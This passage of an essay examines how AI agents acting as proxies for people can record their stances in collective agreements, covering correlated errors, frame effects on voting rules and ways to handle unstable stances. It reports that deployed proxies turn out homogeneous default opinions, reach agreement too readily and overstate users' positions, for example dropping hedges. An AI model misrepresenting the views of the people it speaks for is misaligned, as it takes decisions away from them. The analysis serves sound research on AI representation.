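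Now suppose that one frame in four lowers every proxy's probability of accepting to 0.30. Unanimous acceptance falls to about 27%, because it almost never happens under that frame. Majority acceptance falls to about 75%, because the principle nearly always fails under that frame and nearly always passes under the others. Averaged over the frames, each proxy now accepts 78.75% of the time. The last line of the table shows what would happen if each proxy had that average but varied independently:

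| How the proxies vary | All twenty accept | At least eleven accept |
|---|---|---|
| Each accepts 95% of the time, independently | 36% | Almost 100% |
| One frame in four lowers all of them to 30% | 27% | 75% |
| Each accepts 78.75% of the time, independently | 0.8% | 99.6% |

Veto rules are vulnerable to individual noise because one stray rejection can block a principle, while majority rules are more vulnerable to shared shifts, which move many votes at once. A drafter who knows only that each proxy accepts a principle 78.75% of the time can't tell whether it is almost sure to win a majority or will lose the vote one time in four.

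Repeating a question reduces the random variation in a proxy's answers but doesn't remove the effect of the frame. If the drafter asks each proxy five times under the ordinary frames and takes its most common answer, unanimous acceptance rises from 36% to 98%. Under the unfavourable frame, the same procedure lowers each proxy's chance of accepting from 30% to 16%.

A veto can also fail when proxies share a shift towards acceptance. Suppose five people would all object to a rule, and each of their proxies has a 20% chance of missing the objection. If the proxies err independently, all five miss it about once in 3,000 runs. If they run on the same model and always miss it together, all five miss it in one run out of five, so five vetoes protect these people no better than one would.

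*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) measures how often models make the same mistakes, using 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks with known answers, such as checking facts and reviewing code. A score of 0 means that errors are independent, and 1 means that the voters are effectively one voter. The median for repeated samples from a single model was 1.00, and a majority vote among three such samples brought almost no improvement. Models from different families averaged about 0.6.

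Even a very large committee keeps some of this shared error. In a simplified version of their model where all members are alike, the majority of an unlimited committee is wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where p is each member's accuracy (above one half), ρ is the correlation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the majority is wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one member. If the errors were independent, a large enough committee would almost never be wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the best single model outperformed a whole panel, because the panel's majority diluted its vote with weaker, redundant ones.

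None of these models represented a person. Proxies have different dossiers, which should make their errors less alike, but perhaps only slightly when the dossiers contain little about the proposal.

### Shared tendencies in deployed proxies

Habermolt, a working public platform that Low and colleagues described in May 2026, gives each user an AI agent that interviews them, keeps a written profile of them, and takes part in discussions for them. The agent can join a discussion on its own and write an opinion from the profile. If the user asks it to join, it first interviews them on the topic.

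Opinions written without a topic interview were more alike. Their average similarity to other such opinions in the same discussion, measured from numerical representations of the texts, was 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", although almost all the agents had a substantial profile to draw on. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747. Longer profiles did not make opinions more distinctive.

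Similarity between agents' opinions does not measure instability, because agents can agree or disagree with one another whether or not their opinions change between runs. Also, only 33 opinions had a topic interview, and users had chosen the topics for those. Still, the results suggest that agents with little information fall back on similar defaults. If so, one change of frame could plausibly move many of them together.

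Users can correct what an agent writes for them, but only 8 of the 91 who submitted opinions through a platform-hosted agent ever revised one. The lack of revisions from the other 83 is weak evidence that they approved, since some may never have looked. Those who asked for changes often wanted weaker claims. One changed a description of AI from "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure", and another changed "always" to "generally" and added an exception for national security. The platform's instructions forbid agents to hedge or present both sides, which may explain some of the overstatement. In an agreement, similar overstatement could turn "yes, if you tell me first" into an unconditional "yes".

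Proxies may also agree too readily. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), agents represented simulated people in 1,000 discussions about rules for swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. To create lasting disagreement, the researchers had to make the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities.

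In nearly 6,000 of these budget discussions, the final budget was closer to a simulated person's preference when their agent wrote longer messages, was less cooperative, stated its preferences in numbers or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. Two agents with equally stable stances may therefore have unequal influence on an agreement, for reasons unrelated to the people they represent.

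### What to enter for an unstable stance

A drafter has at least four options. The table applies them to the scientist's proxy in the 80-run example:

| What the drafter enters | Entry for the scientist | What happens to her veto |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer | Accept | It disappears |
| The distribution | 75% accept, 25% reject | It depends on a cutoff or a random draw |
| Only the stable part | No stance on this rule | It depends on how the agreement treats a blank |
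| Nothing until she answers | No stance yet | She keeps it |

Entering the most common answer removes most random noise, and it may be good enough for a vote that isn't close. But it also removes objections that only one frame brings out. For example, wording C might be the only one that draws attention to the lack of permission. It also hides how close the result was. If twenty proxies each accept in 51% of runs, the record shows unanimous consent, although all twenty would accept in fewer than two of every million rounds of independent answers.

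The distribution preserves that information, but the drafter still has to turn it into a vote. If the drafter draws an answer at random, the scientist vetoes the rule a quarter of the time. With twenty such parties varying independently, the rule passes only 0.3% of the time. A cutoff avoids the random draw but gives power to whoever sets it. The scientist has a veto if her proxy must reject the rule in at least 20% of runs, but not if it must do so in at least 30%.

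The proxy's 25% rejection rate also doesn't measure the scientist's own doubt. *Answering the persona, not the person* proposes that simulations first estimate the average answer for people with a given profile and then add individual deviations. These deviations should match how real people differ, how their answers to different questions correlate, and how stable those answers are over time. Like Bang and colleagues' invented deviations, they wouldn't show where the scientist herself stands. The drafter of an agreement can probably best use a distribution to identify whom to ask.

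The drafter can enter only the stable part of a standpoint, which consists of the stances that no tested frame reverses. This approach is similar to unambiguous choice. For example, the scientist's proxy might always reject a rule that lets anyone read anyone's files and always accept one that requires her permission each time. The drafter would record both stances and leave the stance on the disputed rule blank.

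Under a veto rule, that blank has to count as either consent or refusal. If it counts as consent, the scientist loses her veto on the questions where her proxy is least reliable. If it counts as refusal, unstable proxies can block almost everything. With twenty parties and a 10% chance of a blank for each, at least one is blank 88% of the time. Habermolt handles a similar gap with a neutral default, placing each newly proposed statement in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until that agent updates it. A veto rule has no equivalent default, because a party either uses its veto or doesn't.

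The stable part may also be too general to settle anything. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement and found a trade-off between how well a statement represented the agents' views and how easily someone could act on it. Two other models judged the platform's own method the most representative, but scored the usability of its statements at only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5. A score of 2 means that a statement gives a direction without specifics. Everyone's proxy might consistently accept "colleagues should respect one another's privacy", but this doesn't settle whether the assistant may open a file.

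The remaining option is to enter nothing until the person answers. *From Role to Person* (2026) holds that agents standing in for a particular absent person should never commit actions on that person's behalf. Under this view, even a stable stance would need the person's confirmation. A less strict policy would be to ask only about unstable stances. Twenty parties considering fifty rules have 1,000 stances. If 5% are unstable, the drafter has to ask 50 questions, an average of two or three per person.

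People may welcome being asked. In a study with 746 participants, Anthis and colleagues compared three ways of contributing to a policy: joining a discussion directly, having an agent speak for you, and giving your views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Most participants preferred to take part themselves. Agents still closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The researchers recommend using agents to amplify people's input rather than replace it.

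When a person holds a veto, asking them is the only one of the four options that reliably leaves the decision with them. Under a majority vote, the drafter can first check whether the unstable stances could change the result. If fourteen of twenty proxies firmly accept a rule, two firmly reject it and four are unstable, the rule passes however those four vote. If nine firmly accept, five firmly reject and six are unstable, the result depends on the six, so the drafter needs to ask some of them. This check is a sensible use of the outcome standard, as long as nobody then cites the unstable parties as supporters.

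### Agreeing on opportunities

The economist Robert Sugden suggests changing what the parties agree about. In his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, he argued that economists should stop looking for consistent "true" preferences beneath people's inconsistent choices. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he suggests that context may affect people's sense of what matters in life as well as their choices. If so, removing the errors from someone's choices might not reveal a stable preference.

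He instead advises people to seek agreement on opportunities. He claims that having more options is in each person's interest, whatever they turn out to prefer. He compares this to choosing a pension at 30, when you can judge that a larger pension is better without knowing whether you will spend it on a cruise, care or your children.

For the file rule, the parties could agree that each owner may choose whether an AI assistant can open their files and may change that choice at any time. The scientist's proxy would no longer have to predict her choice, so it wouldn't matter that its predictions vary with wording. Unlike unambiguous choice, this proposal doesn't require her choices to be consistent across frames. The parties would still need a default for owners who never choose, and since many people leave defaults alone, some of the original dispute would return.

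One objection is that people sometimes want fewer options. In *Normative Economics Without the Concept of Preference*, Mitrouchev discusses Sugden's example of Jane, who can choose fruit or cake today and again tomorrow but would like to remove cake from tomorrow's menu. Sugden's criterion ranks the larger menu higher, even though Jane wants the smaller one. The scientist might similarly prefer a fixed ban on opening her files, because colleagues could press her to change a setting but not a ban. *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) argues that the criterion is an unconvincing basis for agreement because it assumes that people who are unsure of their future preferences will reject every form of self-constraint. Sugden concedes that the book has relatively little on this problem and doubts that it is common.

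Opportunities can also conflict. If the scientist can close her files, a colleague on a night shift loses the option of opening one in an emergency. Sugden accepts that this happens in markets too, where one person's choices can reduce the options of others who never consented. Deciding whose option matters more brings back the disagreement that the proposal was meant to avoid. The approach seems most useful for rules that can differ from person to person, and less useful when everyone has to live under the same rule, such as one on whether an office uses an AI assistant at all.

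### What to report and when to withhold

A simulated standpoint can remain in an agreement after the people who entered it have forgotten their doubts about it. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) warn in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that even a provisional simulation can gain authority once it enters an official record, and that later models may then use it as a baseline. They want developers to publish who built a simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it and who should interpret it. They also argue that whoever commissions a simulation shouldn't control its validation, and that the people affected should have a formal way to contest it.

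For one person's stance in an agreement, a short report could cover:

- the full text of the proposal, the dossier, the model version and the date
- every wording and order tested, who chose them, and the number of acceptances and rejections under each, including repeats of the same prompt
- how the proxy responded to a bare objection and to an argument with reasons
- how well it predicted the person's own answers to similar questions, and how consistent those answers were
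- the rule that turned its answers into a stance, how the agreement treats a blank, and whether the result would change if this stance changed sides
- what the person authorised, whether they have confirmed the stance, and how they can withdraw it

The report should also list the agreements that use the stance, so that a person who corrects their proxy doesn't have to search for those that still rely on the old answer. On Habermolt, correcting an agent's profile changes its future contributions but not its earlier ones.

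A drafter should withhold a stance if the person hasn't authorised the proxy to take part in this kind of decision, or if the dossier contains nothing close to the proposal and there are no answers from the person to check the proxy against. The drafter should also withhold a stance that changes when someone objects without giving a reason, unless there is evidence that the person would give way too. If rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changes the stance more often than rerunning the same prompt does, the drafter should withhold the stance whenever the change could affect the result.

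A withheld stance should count as neither acceptance nor rejection. If the other parties can't wait for the scientist, they could adopt the rule for their own files and leave hers closed until she answers.
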